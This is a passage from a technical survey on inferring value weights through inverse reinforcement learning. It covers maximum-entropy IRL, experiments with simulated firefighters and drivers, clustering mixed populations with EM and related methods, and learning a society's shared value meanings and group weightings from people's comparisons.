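Differentiating the first term with respect to $w_i$ gives $\beta R_{v_i}(\tau)$. Differentiating the second gives $\beta$ times the average of $R_{v_i}(\tau')$ over all trajectories, each counted by its probability under the current guess. Averaging over the observed trajectories, and writing the returns in terms of visitation counts, gives

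$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \beta\Big(\underbrace{\sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,R_{v_i}(s,a)}_{\text{agent's average return}} - \underbrace{\sum_{s,a} \hat\mu(s,a)\,R_{v_i}(s,a)}_{\text{predicted average return}}\Big)$$

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the same difference for dynamics that involve chance. If the agent scores higher on a value than the current weights predict, the search raises that value's weight. The search stops when the predicted average return on every value equals the agent's.

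The driver with weights (2/3, 1/3) and $\beta = 10$ uses the highway on 66% of trips and so averages −2.00 on efficiency and −1.47 on sustainability. An observer who knows $\beta$ and starts from equal weights predicts the highway on 92% of trips, with averages of −2.08 and −1.26. The driver does better on efficiency than predicted and worse on sustainability, so the observer increases the efficiency weight $w$ until the predicted averages match the driver's, at $w = 2/3$.

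With noisy choices, the observer can therefore find a single weight instead of an interval, because the frequency of a choice shows how strongly the driver prefers it. But that weight depends on the assumed $\beta$, and the same 66% gives a weight of 0.715 if the observer assumes $\beta = 50$. If the weights do not have to sum to one during the search, their total can play the role of $\beta$, and dividing by that total gives the value weights. As before, this works only if the choices involve different trade-offs. If the observer instead fixes both the total and the wrong $\beta$, the averages will generally not all match.

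The name "maximum entropy" comes from another way to derive the same result. Many policies could produce the agent's average returns. Gleave and Toyer show that choosing the most random of them, the one with the highest causal entropy, gives the soft policy above, where the weights are the multipliers that enforce the match to those returns. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes this as choosing the least biased explanation of the data.

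"Causal" means that the randomness at each step depends only on what the agent knows by then. An older version applies the exponential rule to whole trajectories even when outcomes are uncertain, so it can treat a lucky outcome as something the agent chose and predict too much risk-taking. The two versions agree when the dynamics are deterministic, as in both test environments here.

A policy that matches the agent's average return on each value earns the same average total under the agent's true weights, whatever those are, because the total is a weighted sum of the returns. The observer can therefore produce behaviour that is just as good by the agent's own standards even with the wrong weights.

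### Firefighters: close to exact recovery

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated firefighters with six weightings of professionalism and proximity, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2. When the method used the true reward vector, the recovered weights equalled the true ones to three decimal places. When it used the reward vector learned from comparisons, every recovered weight was within about 0.002 of the true one. For example, it recovered (0.4, 0.6) as (0.401, 0.601).

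They also checked whether the recovered value systems ranked 1,000 random pairs of trajectories correctly, using the learned rewards and the same tolerance for ties as before. Accuracy ranged from 99.2% to 99.6%. This is a stronger result than reproducing the behaviour, because a competent firefighter would never produce many of the random trajectories.

The conditions were very favourable for recovering the weights. The simulated firefighters chose their actions by soft value iteration, the same procedure that the algorithm uses to predict them, so the assumed model of choice was exactly right. Because their choices were noisy, every change in the weights changed the action probabilities at least a little. The two values also conflict. Moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raised the average return on professionalism from 4.26 to 4.89 and lowered the return on proximity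 from 3.51 to 2.91.

### Roadworld: different weights, the same routes

The Roadworld drivers always took the best route under their weights. The algorithm reproduced their visitation counts exactly in every repetition, but it often failed to recover the weights. The table shows five of the ten weightings, with the values in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Recovered weights | Ranking accuracy |
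|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.012, 0.011, 0.977) | 99.2% |
| (0, 0.33, 0.67) | (0.148, 0.405, 0.447) | 95.0% |
| (0.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.541, 0.318, 0.141) | 97.8% |
| (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.335, 0.351, 0.314) | 98.3% |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.009, 0.982, 0.009) | 99.8% |

The driver in the second row does not care about sustainability, yet sustainability makes up 15% of the recovered weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute such errors to the correlation between fuel use and travel time. For instance, a primary road takes less fuel and time per unit of length than a residential street, so a driver who wants to save time will often save fuel too.

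The correlation is not perfect, since secondary and tertiary roads in the experiment's cost table use less fuel than primary roads but take 3.5 times as long over the same distance. Over whole routes, however, efficiency and sustainability lead to very similar results. Drivers who cared only about sustainability spent 1% more time than drivers who cared only about efficiency, while the efficiency drivers used 2.4% more fuel. Drivers who cared only about comfort took 13% longer than the efficiency drivers. Drivers' routes therefore clearly reflect how much they value comfort but barely reflect how they weigh efficiency against sustainability.

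Two of the simulated drivers have different value weights, but their average returns differ by no more than 0.002 on any value. One has weights (0, 0.33, 0.67) and ignores sustainability, and the other weighs all three values equally. On this road network, an observer would therefore have great difficulty telling a driver who is indifferent to sustainability from one who gives it a third of the weight.

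Weights are even harder to recover when the agent always chooses the best route, because a whole region of weightings then leads to the same routes, as in the two-route example. Once the predicted counts equal the observed ones, the gradient is zero and the search stops, wherever it is in that region. In all eight cases where the true weights on sustainability and efficiency differed, the recovered weights were closer together than the true ones. If the same happened with real drivers, the results would understate how much people disagree.

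Many of the random pairs behind the 95% ranking accuracy are probably easy, because a long detour tends to be worse on every value and any sensible weighting will rank it lower. The errors should be concentrated among pairs where the route that uses less fuel takes longer, which are the pairs that reveal what a driver cares about. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the learned functions generalise well, but the errors could matter a good deal if the road network changed, as a later section discusses.

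To fix this, the observer needs trips on which fuel and time conflict, not just more trips on the same roads. Otherwise, the observer should at least report the whole range of weights that fit. One way to find that range is Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward. Gleave and Toyer note that it scales badly, but a fixed reward vector leaves few unknowns. With three values and steps of 0.01, there are 5,151 weightings to try, each needing one run of soft value iteration.

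### What a finite sample would add

In both environments, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues computed the agent's visitation counts $\mu$ from its true policy rather than estimating them from recorded trajectories, as an observer of real people would have to. The results therefore show what the method recovers from unlimited data.

The gradient depends on the state-action counts only through the average return on each value, so the observer has to estimate just two averages well. Sampling error would therefore be smaller than one might expect in Firefighters, where most samples would miss many of the 8,400 combinations of state and action.

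In the two-route example, for the driver with $w = 2/3$ and a known $\beta$ of 10, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.04 after 20 trips and 0.02 after 100. If the routes differed by a tenth as much on each value, the standard error after 100 trips would be about 0.18. Correlated values also increase the error, because they leave few routes that trade one value against the other.

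The Firefighters results allow another rough estimate of the error in a recovered weight. Average returns over 1,000 sampled trajectories typically varied by 0.02 to 0.06 between repetitions. Moving the professionalism weight from 0 to 1 changes each average by only about 0.6, so this variation corresponds to an error of several hundredths in the weight. A weight recovered with that error is still useful, but the error is more than ten times the reported 0.002, and few real firefighters will supply 1,000 comparable records.

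Sampling would also leave some routes out. The Roadworld counts included the best route to the destination from every road segment, but a real driver makes a handful of regular trips. These supply fewer inequalities, so a larger region of weights remains possible.

### Training a network to infer the weights

Lu and colleagues had already approached the problem differently. They first train a single agent that can act on any weighting, then have it generate demonstrations for a grid of weightings. They train a neural network to predict the weights from the demonstrations' average returns. The network can then infer a new agent's weights from that agent's average returns, without further search.

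They compared this with two older IRL methods that train a new agent for every guess. One tries weights at random, and the other adjusts them according to the difference in average returns. They added mistakes to half of the demonstrations by having the agent sometimes take its second- or third-best action. In Convex Deep Sea Treasure, the network put every weight in the right range. Its error was 95% to 98% lower than the older methods' in a traffic game with five objectives, and about 75% lower in a game about gathering items. In the gathering game, it also recovered a negative weight for an agent that wanted a rival to fail, which is a kind of weight that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues exclude.

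This test was again favourable, because the same simulator produced the training and test demonstrations, with the same proportion of mistakes, and each test input averaged 100 demonstrations. The network learns to infer the simulated agent's weights from its behaviour, so it will be reliable for people only if they plan and err in similar ways. Lu and colleagues leave human demonstrations to future work. *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-Objective Residential Energy Management* (Lu, Mannion and Mason, 2024) applies the method to household energy use, where cost competes with comfort.

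*Promptable Behaviors* (2023) combines the two approaches by training one policy for all weightings, then picking the weights that make the demonstrated actions most likely, as maximum-entropy IRL does. Some newer work uses comparisons instead of behaviour. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) infers several reward functions from noisy comparisons, and *LEMUR* (2026) uses feedback from teachers who disagree to learn both the objectives and the policies that balance them. LEMUR's main tests use scripted teachers, with a small experiment on human feedback.

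### Value systems that weights cannot express

These methods all assume that a fixed weighted sum describes what the agent wants. A strict priority does not fit that form. A driver who always takes the faster route, however small the gain, might save 3.6 seconds (0.001 hours) at a cost of 0.8 in fuel. That choice requires an efficiency weight of at least 0.9988, and a smaller saving would require a higher one. Weights can reproduce a strict priority on any finite list of routes, but may fail to do so when a new route is added.

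When a driver applies a threshold, their choices can imply contradictory weights. Suppose a driver takes the quickest route that uses no more than 1.5 units of fuel. This driver chooses the highway over the city route, which implies an efficiency weight of at most 0.73. Between routes scoring (−2.0, −1.4) and (−2.1, −0.4), the driver takes the first, which implies a weight of at least 0.91. No weight satisfies both conditions, but maximum-entropy IRL would still return one and treat the misfit as noise.

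Such rules matter for values because people may refuse to trade some limits for gains elsewhere. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) argues that putting a weight on an ethical constraint is unacceptable, and describes an alternative in which the agent pursues one objective while meeting thresholds on the others. Thresholds also complicate planning. For a driver with a fuel limit, the best next road depends on the fuel already used as well as the current road. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that non-linear preferences break the additivity that value iteration relies on.

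A partial remedy is to infer the limits separately. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) infers constraints that all the experts share, along with each expert's own linear weights. This could capture a rule that everyone follows, but not a limit that one person sets privately.

Some reasonable compromises also can't rank first under any weighting. Suppose three routes score (−1, −3), (−3, −1) and (−2.1, −2.1). Someone who dislikes extremes could reasonably choose the third, and neither of the others beats it on both values. But whatever the weights, one of the extreme routes scores at least −2, while the middle route always scores −2.1. If a driver takes the middle route every day, the fit at $\beta = 10$ gives equal weights and predicts that route on only 16% of trips, so the observer would at least notice that something is wrong.

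How serious this limitation is depends on what the agent cares about. Alternating between the two extreme routes gives an average of (−2, −2), which beats the middle route on both values. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that the set of achievable average returns is convex if agents may randomise, and *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that each point on the set's frontier of best compromises can then be reached with some linear weighting. An agent concerned only with long-run averages therefore has no reason to take the middle route. But a good average will not satisfy someone who wants each trip to be tolerable, and people often judge comfort or safety this way.

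Equal weights also don't determine how often an agent that randomises takes each route. The two extreme routes tie under these weights, so an agent that takes the first on half its trips and one that takes it on 80% are both optimal. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that an agent with linear weights never needs to mix policies. With a non-linear preference, the best policy may be a mixture of up to as many deterministic policies as there are objectives, according to *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026). The proportions of such a mixture carry information about the agent's preference that equal weights do not record.

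Finally, weights may change with context. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of a driver who generally favours efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. A single set of weights would not distinguish the two attitudes. A neural network could represent the switch but would be hard to interpret, so they suggest learning separate weights for separate conditions. If the observer knows the conditions in advance, the existing algorithm can do this by treating "sustainability in dense areas" and "sustainability elsewhere" as two values. That doubles the number of weights to estimate from the same trips. Discovering the conditions from behaviour is harder, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave it to future work.

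## Sorting the trajectories of a mixed population into groups

To fit one agent's weights, an observer has to know which trajectories belong to that agent, or at least to agents with the same weights. Traffic records often combine trips by drivers with different priorities, and those priorities aren't recorded.

Fitting one set of weights to the whole pool gives a misleading answer. Suppose half of a city's drivers put a weight of 0.2 on efficiency and the other half 0.9, and all of them choose between the city route and the highway with $\beta = 5$. Under the exponential rule, the sustainability-minded half take the highway on 95% of trips and the efficiency-minded half on 28%, for 61% overall. The single efficiency weight that predicts 61% is 0.64. It reproduces the population's average return on both values, which is all the fitting procedure requires, but no driver has a weight near 0.64.

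The observer can detect the error from repeated choices. If every driver had a weight of 0.64, 29% of them would use the same route on three trips in a row, whereas in the mixed population 62% do. With only one such trip per driver, the observer couldn't tell the two populations apart, because both take the highway 61% of the time. Sorting people into groups therefore requires several choices from each person.

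### When one reward is enough

There is one kind of population for which pooling makes sense. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that everyone's weights are random perturbations of the same underlying weights:

$$W_i = W^* + \eta_i$$

The perturbations $\eta_i$ are drawn independently from the same distribution, and very large ones are rare. Each agent acts optimally for its own perturbed weights. The aim is to find a policy that does well under $W^*$, which no agent holds exactly.

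Under these conditions, an observer can pool all the trajectories and run any IRL algorithm that matches average returns, such as maximum-entropy IRL. The resulting policy performs about as well under $W^*$ as copying one agent picked at random. Noothigattu and colleagues prove an upper bound on its average shortfall from the best policy. The bound grows with the size of the perturbations and in proportion to the number of features (here, values). More data will not remove the shortfall, because the pool always includes agents whose perturbed weights lead them to worse policies. The method may also need very many agents, though Noothigattu and colleagues point to an earlier project that gathered judgements on ethical dilemmas from 1.3 million people.

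In the worst case, no algorithm can do better than copying a random agent. Noothigattu and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which each action is best for a third of the agents. Two different underlying weight vectors produce this split, and they disagree about which action is best. Even observing infinitely many agents would not reveal which vector is the true one.

They do better in a restricted setting with a single state and normally distributed perturbations to each agent's weights. Their algorithm searches for the underlying weights that predict the observed split of choices across the population. In one test, 500 simulated agents chose between options scoring (1, 1), (2, −δ) and (−δ, 2), with underlying weights of (1, 1). The balanced option, (1, 1), is best under those weights, since it totals 2 and the others total 2 − δ. But when δ is small, an agent whose weights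 tilt slightly to one side prefers an extreme option, so few agents choose the balanced one. With perturbations of standard deviation 1, the balanced option becomes the most popular only when δ reaches about 1. At values of δ well below that, the algorithm still identified the balanced option as best in every run.

Whether this exception applies to values depends on why people differ. Noothigattu and colleagues use an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people share a moral grammar but apply it imperfectly, much as fluent speakers make slips. On this view, a driver's departure from the shared weights is an error, and averaging is the right way to remove it. But if the drivers with weights of 0.2 and 0.9 really have different priorities, there is no shared weight to recover. Noothigattu and colleagues exclude populations with widely divergent rewards because the pooled policy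 may not be coherent.

### Expectation-maximisation

An observer who knew which drivers belonged together could fit each group's weights with the single-agent method, and one who knew each group's weights could use the exponential rule to infer which group each driver probably belonged to. When both are unknown, the observer can use expectation-maximisation (EM), a general statistical method for data with hidden labels, which starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the memberships and refitting the weights. Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues first applied EM to IRL in 2011. Learning several rewards from unlabelled trajectories is called multi-intention IRL.

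Let $\rho_k$ be group $k$'s share of the population, $W_k$ its value weights and $\tau_i$ the record of driver $i$. The expectation step computes the probability that driver $i$ belongs to group $k$:

$$u_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k\,P(\tau_i \mid W_k)}{\sum_l \rho_l\,P(\tau_i \mid W_l)}$$

The maximisation step then updates the group sizes and weights, where $N$ is the number of drivers:

$$\rho_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u_{ik}, \qquad W_k = \arg\max_W \sum_i u_{ik} \log P(\tau_i \mid W)$$

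The refit works as it does for one agent, except that each record counts in proportion to its membership probability. Many versions treat every trajectory as a separate record. If the observer knows which trips belong to the same driver, combining them into one record is better, as in the following example.

A driver takes the highway twice and then the city route. The observer starts with two groups of equal size, whose efficiency weights are 0.2 and 0.9, and with $\beta = 5$.

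| | Efficiency weight 0.2 | Efficiency weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the highway | 0.948 | 0.279 |
| Probability of the city route | 0.052 | 0.721 |
| Probability of highway, highway, city | 0.047 | 0.056 |
| Probability that the driver belongs to the group | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The driver took the highway twice and the city route once, and is still slightly more likely to belong to the efficiency group. Each highway trip favours the sustainability group by a factor of 3.4, but the single city trip favours the efficiency group by a factor of 13.8, because sustainability-minded drivers almost never take that route. A fourth trip would make the driver's group much clearer. Another highway trip would raise the probability of the sustainability group to 0.74, and another city trip would lower it to 0.06.

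For the maximisation step, suppose there are three more drivers: one took the highway on all three trips, one on a single trip and one on none. Their probabilities of belonging to the sustainability group are 0.98, 0.02 and nearly zero. Adding the first driver's 0.46 gives an expected total of about 1.45 members among the four drivers, so the group's estimated share of the population falls from 50% to 36%. If each trip counts in proportion to its driver's probability of membership, the group takes the highway on 89% of trips, which corresponds to an efficiency weight of 0.35. The other group's weight stays at about 0.90.

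The observer then recomputes the memberships from the new weights and sizes, refits, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Here EM ends with two groups of equal size, whose efficiency weights are 0.49 and 0.97. The driver who was almost evenly split at the start now belongs to the more sustainability-minded group with probability 0.79. This change comes entirely from the other drivers' records, since this driver has made no further trips.

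### How many groups?

Babeş-Vroman's method requires the observer to choose the number of groups in advance, which is awkward because the records may not show whether there are distinct groups. For the four drivers, the two groups that EM found predict equal numbers of drivers with three, two, one and no highway trips, which matches the records exactly. But a population with no groups, in which drivers' probabilities of taking the highway are spread evenly from 0 to 1, predicts the same thing (though it would take a $\beta$ above 5 to produce such a spread). Only longer records could distinguish two groups from a continuum.

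*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives every demonstration its own reward function instead of sorting demonstrations into groups. The reward functions all come from a shared distribution, which the observer also has to estimate. The observer can then infer the rewards of someone with few recorded trips partly from what is typical of the population. Each demonstrator also has a separate rationality parameter. The model makes each reward function's values sum to one over all states, to keep the scale of the rewards distinct from this parameter.

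Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's simplest algorithm draws thousands of candidate populations at random, computes how each simulated demonstrator would behave, and gives more weight to the candidates under which the real demonstrations are more probable. But they called a fixed form like the exponential rule awkward and hard to justify, so in a second model the observer instead states how far from optimal the demonstrators are likely to be. The algorithm infers which policies could have produced the data, then looks for rewards under which those policies fall short of optimal by no more than the stated amount. This suits an observer who has a rough idea of people's competence but no theory of how they err. Neither model yields a list of groups, so an observer who wants to describe a society by a handful of value systems would have to add a step.

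In 2012, Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim kept the groups but let the data influence their number. They used a Dirichlet process mixture, a statistical model with no upper limit on the number of groups. It assigns trajectories one at a time. If $M_k$ of the other $M-1$ trajectories are already in group $k$, the prior probabilities for the remaining one are

$$P(\text{group } k) = \frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{new group}) = \frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

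where the concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how readily new groups form. With $\alpha = 1$ and nine trajectories already in groups of six and three, the tenth joins them with prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and starts a new group with probability 0.1. The algorithm multiplies each of these numbers by how probable the trajectory is under that group's reward. A trajectory that no existing reward explains therefore has a good chance of starting its own group.

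The observer still has to choose $\alpha$, which affects the number of groups. With $\alpha = 1$, the expected number before seeing any behaviour is about three for 10 trajectories and more than seven for 1,000. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of $\alpha$ on simulated agents with three different rewards. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. Lower values produced fewer groups and higher values produced more, and in both cases the resulting policies scored worse on the agents' true rewards.

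Bighashdel and colleagues also replaced Choi and Kim's linear rewards with a neural network. All groups share its lower layers, and each group has its own output layer. To keep the computation manageable, their faster algorithm randomly assigns each trajectory to one group according to the membership probabilities, and deletes any group that becomes empty. They varied the true number of rewards from one to six and compared the adaptive versions with versions fixed at two or five groups. The fixed versions did worse when their number was wrong, while the adaptive ones were less sensitive to the true number. The new method also outperformed those of Babeş-Vroman and of Choi and Kim, especially where rewards depended on the surroundings in non-linear ways. That advantage matters less for inferring value weights, because each group's reward is assumed to be linear in the reward vector once that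 vector is known.

The problem is harder with real people, as Islam (2026) found in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, which studied university students using a tutoring program on probability. For each problem, the students chose whether to solve it alone, solve it with the program, or study a worked solution. Islam selected the 53 of 128 students who had learned most successfully and ran a form of EM, increasing the number of groups until one was empty or the fit hardly improved. This gave four groups of 25, 13, 11 and 4 students.

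Grouping the students helped to predict choices that the model had not seen. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.877 for the grouped model and 0.836 for a single policy. In three sets of hospital records, grouping raised this score from 0.635 to 0.779 in one, raised it slightly in another, and lowered it from 0.640 to 0.597 in the third. When Islam used only the 24 students from one semester, the same procedure found five groups, two of which had just two members each. Fewer students produced more groups, so the number of groups probably depends as much on the stopping rule as on the students. The procedure also fits a policy to each group rather than value weights, so it identifies different study habits but doesn't show whether they reflect different priorities.

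### Where the search starts

Even with the right number of groups, EM can settle on a poor solution, because each step only improves the current guess. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, propose a better starting point. They describe each trajectory by its feature totals (the equivalent of its alignment with each value), group similar trajectories with an ordinary clustering algorithm, fit a reward to each cluster and start EM from there.

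They prove that this starting point is close to a solution if the groups are well separated. For this to hold, each group's typical trajectories must lie close together in the space of feature totals, with a margin between them and all other trajectories. Less than half of a group may be atypical, and the clustering algorithm must put most trajectories in the right cluster. The guarantee improves rapidly as the margin grows.

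Their main test was a simulated grid with lanes of three materials, such as water, dirt and grass. Each agent had to cross the grid and preferred one of the materials. The table compares the warm start with random starts, averaged over 100 repetitions with 100 trajectories each.

| | Warm start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| EM steps until convergence | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| Misfit to new trajectories (negative log-likelihood) | 19.65 | 20.05 |
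| Grouping error (0 is perfect) | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Loss from acting on the learned rewards | 3.70 | 6.75 |

Random starts led to clearly worse groups and rewards, even though the difference in misfit is small and within the margin of error. In a study of real people, there are no true labels to check against, so an observer who knows only how well a model fits could easily accept the wrong groups. Running EM from many starting points and comparing the resulting groups would at least show whether they are stable.

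The separation condition is also hard to meet. In the two-route example, every trip has one of two pairs of scores and both kinds of driver use both routes, so clustering single trips would group them by route rather than by kind of driver. Clustering each driver's average scores over many trips would work better. When people travel between different places, total time and fuel depend mostly on distance, so the clusters could reflect how far people live from work.

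Snoswell and colleagues met some of these difficulties with GPS records of taxis in Porto, Portugal, on a map of 292,604 road segments. A preliminary analysis suggested about three groups, but they overlapped substantially. One version of the warm start still saved about two EM steps, while another saved none, and the fit was about the same as from random starts. An estimated 85% to 90% of drivers preferred roads with higher speed limits. Drivers also differed in their preferences for road types and parts of the city, such as the eastern suburbs, but these differences may reflect where their passengers want to go.

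### Rules that everyone follows

Grouping can also go wrong when something other than values restricts people's choices. If roadworks closed the highway, every driver would take the city route, and an observer who did not know about the closure would conclude that they all care a great deal about efficiency.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* adds a search for such restrictions to EM. After each round of assigning trajectories and refitting weights, the algorithm (MOCI) calculates, for each state that nobody visited, how much more probable the observed trajectories would be if that state were forbidden for everyone. The increase is large for an attractive shortcut, because under the fitted weights somebody should have used it, and tiny for a remote corner. MOCI keeps adding the restriction that produces the largest increase until the improvement falls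 below a threshold.

In a demonstration on a 6 × 6 grid, the researchers mixed ten trajectories from an agent that liked grass with ten from one that liked rocks. Neither agent could enter water. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden and inferred the agents' opposite preferences for grass and rocks. It also marked as forbidden several ordinary squares that neither agent had visited. On a 5 × 5 grid, its error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods designed for a single type of agent.

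Modelling the two groups explains very little of that improvement. In a separate comparison over 50 repetitions, MOCI's error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two. Adding the second group made the average trajectory only about 3% more probable. The results support the search for shared rules much more strongly than the sorting of agents. MOCI also needs the number of groups to be set in advance, and it treats every rule as absolute, so it would not suit a speed limit that drivers sometimes break.

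### Grouping by behaviour first

Apart from the warm start, the methods so far group trajectories by the reward that best explains them. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) presents CoMI-IRL, which first groups trajectories that look alike and then learns a reward for each group.

A neural network first turns each trajectory into a list of numbers that summarises it. During training, the network processes every trajectory twice with small random disturbances, and learns to give the two versions similar summaries while keeping the summaries of other trajectories apart. The system then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and finds tightly connected clusters, so nobody has to specify the number of clusters. Finally, it runs ordinary single-reward IRL on each cluster.

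Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots, with 100 demonstrations for each of three or six goals. They compared it with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns the groups and their behaviour together but needs a few labelled examples and a fixed number of groups. The scores measure agreement with the true goals, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

| Robot | True goals | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct number | Ess-InfoGAIL, 12 groups |
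|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Walker2D | 3 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.35 |

The last column shows how much a wrong number of groups can lower the score. Some of the perfect scores were easy to get, however. On Pusher and Hopper, a standard clustering algorithm applied to the raw trajectories also scored 1.00 when it had the right number of groups. These robots also had very distinct goals, such as running forwards or backwards, whereas people's value weights may differ only in degree.

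The Reacher result is the most relevant one for inferring values. Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to touch one of six targets. CoMI-IRL found 12 groups, because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way. Mone and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it reveals strategies missing from the labels and lets a user choose between them. For inferring values, the extra split is a mistake, because the arm's goal is the same with either elbow position.

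The mistake also affected the learned rewards. On a distance scale where 0 means a perfect match with the true reward, CoMI-IRL's separate rewards averaged 0.71, worse than the 0.62 of Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. Each of CoMI-IRL's rewards penalised the other elbow position, although the true reward ignores elbow position. Combining the rewards of both elbow positions by taking the higher of the two reduced the distance to 0.54. To do the same for people, an observer would have to know which groups share a goal, and they couldn't learn that from behaviour alone.

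Drivers with the same values can likewise behave differently because they start from different places. On the two trips in the previous section, the driver with an efficiency weight of 2/3 chose the slower, cleaner route on one and the quicker route that burns more fuel on the other. If two drivers with this weight each made one of these trips, an observer who sorted them by behaviour would probably put them in different groups. EM would easily group them together, because it compares each choice with the alternatives available at the time.

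Grouping trajectories by behaviour first is more useful when the reward functions are unknown and slow to fit, as with these robots. With a known reward vector and two values, each group has only one unknown weight, so grouping before estimating the weights helps less. Clustering could still give EM a starting point, as long as the observer compares people who faced similar choices.

People with different values can also behave alike, and then neither approach can separate them. Any method would put the two Roadworld drivers from the previous section in one group, because they had different weights but nearly identical average returns. To tell such people apart, the observer would need to see trips on which their priorities lead to different routes, or ask them to compare routes they never take, as the method in the next section does.

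## Learning shared value meanings and group weightings together

In 2025, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues introduced a method for learning the value systems of a whole society from people's comparisons between options, including options they would never choose. The method covered one-off choices, and in 2026 they extended it to sequences of choices. Unlike the grouping methods described so far, it doesn't need a reward vector in advance. It learns what the values mean, which groups people fall into and how each group weights the values, all together and from the same people.

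### The value system of a society

The value system of a society $J$ has three parts: one reward vector $\mathbf{R}$ that everybody shares, $L$ lists of value weights $W_1,\dots,W_L$, and an assignment $\beta$ that places each agent $j$ in one group. The agent's reward function is then

$$R_j(s,a) = W_{\beta(j)} \cdot \mathbf{R}(s,a)$$

With $L = 1$ the whole society has one value system, and with $L = |J|$ every agent has its own.

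The data are stated comparisons between trajectories, not just records of behaviour. For each pair of trajectories, an agent says which one promotes each value more, and then which one it prefers overall. With two values, the agent gives three answers per pair. Each answer is 1 (the first trajectory), 0 (the second) or 0.5 (neither), and doesn't record how much better one is.

The authors chose comparisons because a reward learned from behaviour may only separate the best options from the rest. They also expect answering questions during learning to make people reflect on their values. But people may state preferences they don't act on, although a choice between two concrete routes is less hypothetical than a questionnaire about values in general.

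Three scores measure how good a proposed value system is. All three use discordance, $d_j$, the share of agent $j$'s pairs that two rankings order differently. Below, $\preccurlyeq_{v_i,j}$ is agent $j$'s own ranking on value $v_i$, $\preccurlyeq_j$ is its overall ranking, and $\preccurlyeq_{R_{v_i}}$ and $\preccurlyeq_{W_l}$ are the rankings that the learned rewards and weights produce.

$$\text{Coherence}(v_i) = 1 - \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j} d_j\big(\preccurlyeq_{R_{v_i}}, \preccurlyeq_{v_i,j}\big)$$

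$$\text{Representativeness} = 1 - \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j} d_j\big(\preccurlyeq_{W_{\beta(j)}}, \preccurlyeq_{j}\big)$$

$$\text{Conciseness} = \min_{l \neq l'} d\big(\preccurlyeq_{W_l}, \preccurlyeq_{W_{l'}}\big)$$

Coherence measures how well the shared reward for a value matches people's judgements about that value. Representativeness measures how well each group's weighting matches its members' overall preferences. Conciseness is the disagreement $d$ between the two most similar groups, averaged over everyone's pairs. It is low when two groups are nearly duplicates.

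Suppose four drivers each compare the same ten pairs of routes, and a candidate solution puts them in two groups.

| Driver | Group | Comfort judgements matched | Overall preferences matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| B | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| C | 2 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| D | 2 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Coherence for comfort is 38/40, or 0.95, and representativeness is 36/40, or 0.90. If the two groups' weightings order five of the ten pairs differently, conciseness is 0.5.

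More groups usually raise representativeness and lower conciseness. The 2025 paper trades them off by maximising conciseness / (1 − representativeness). In this example, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose D gets a separate group whose weighting matches all ten of D's preferences. Representativeness rises to 0.95, but the new weighting differs from group 2's on only two pairs, so conciseness falls to 0.2 and the ratio to 4. By this measure, D should stay in group 2.

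The 2026 paper instead minimises (1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness), to prioritise representativeness and to handle conciseness scores near zero. Splitting off D lowers this ratio from 0.067 to 0.042, so the same four drivers now form three groups. Conciseness has little influence here because the denominator can only vary between 1 and 2.

Neither ratio includes the number of groups, and conciseness is undefined when there is only one group. The ratios can therefore be used to compare a division into two groups with a division into three, but not to decide whether the society should be divided at all.

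### Why the meanings and the weights have to be fitted together

The learning problem has two levels. The lower level is to find reward vectors that maximise coherence. The upper level is to choose the weights and the assignment with the best ratio, using only those reward vectors. This gives the meanings of the values priority over the fit to people's overall preferences.

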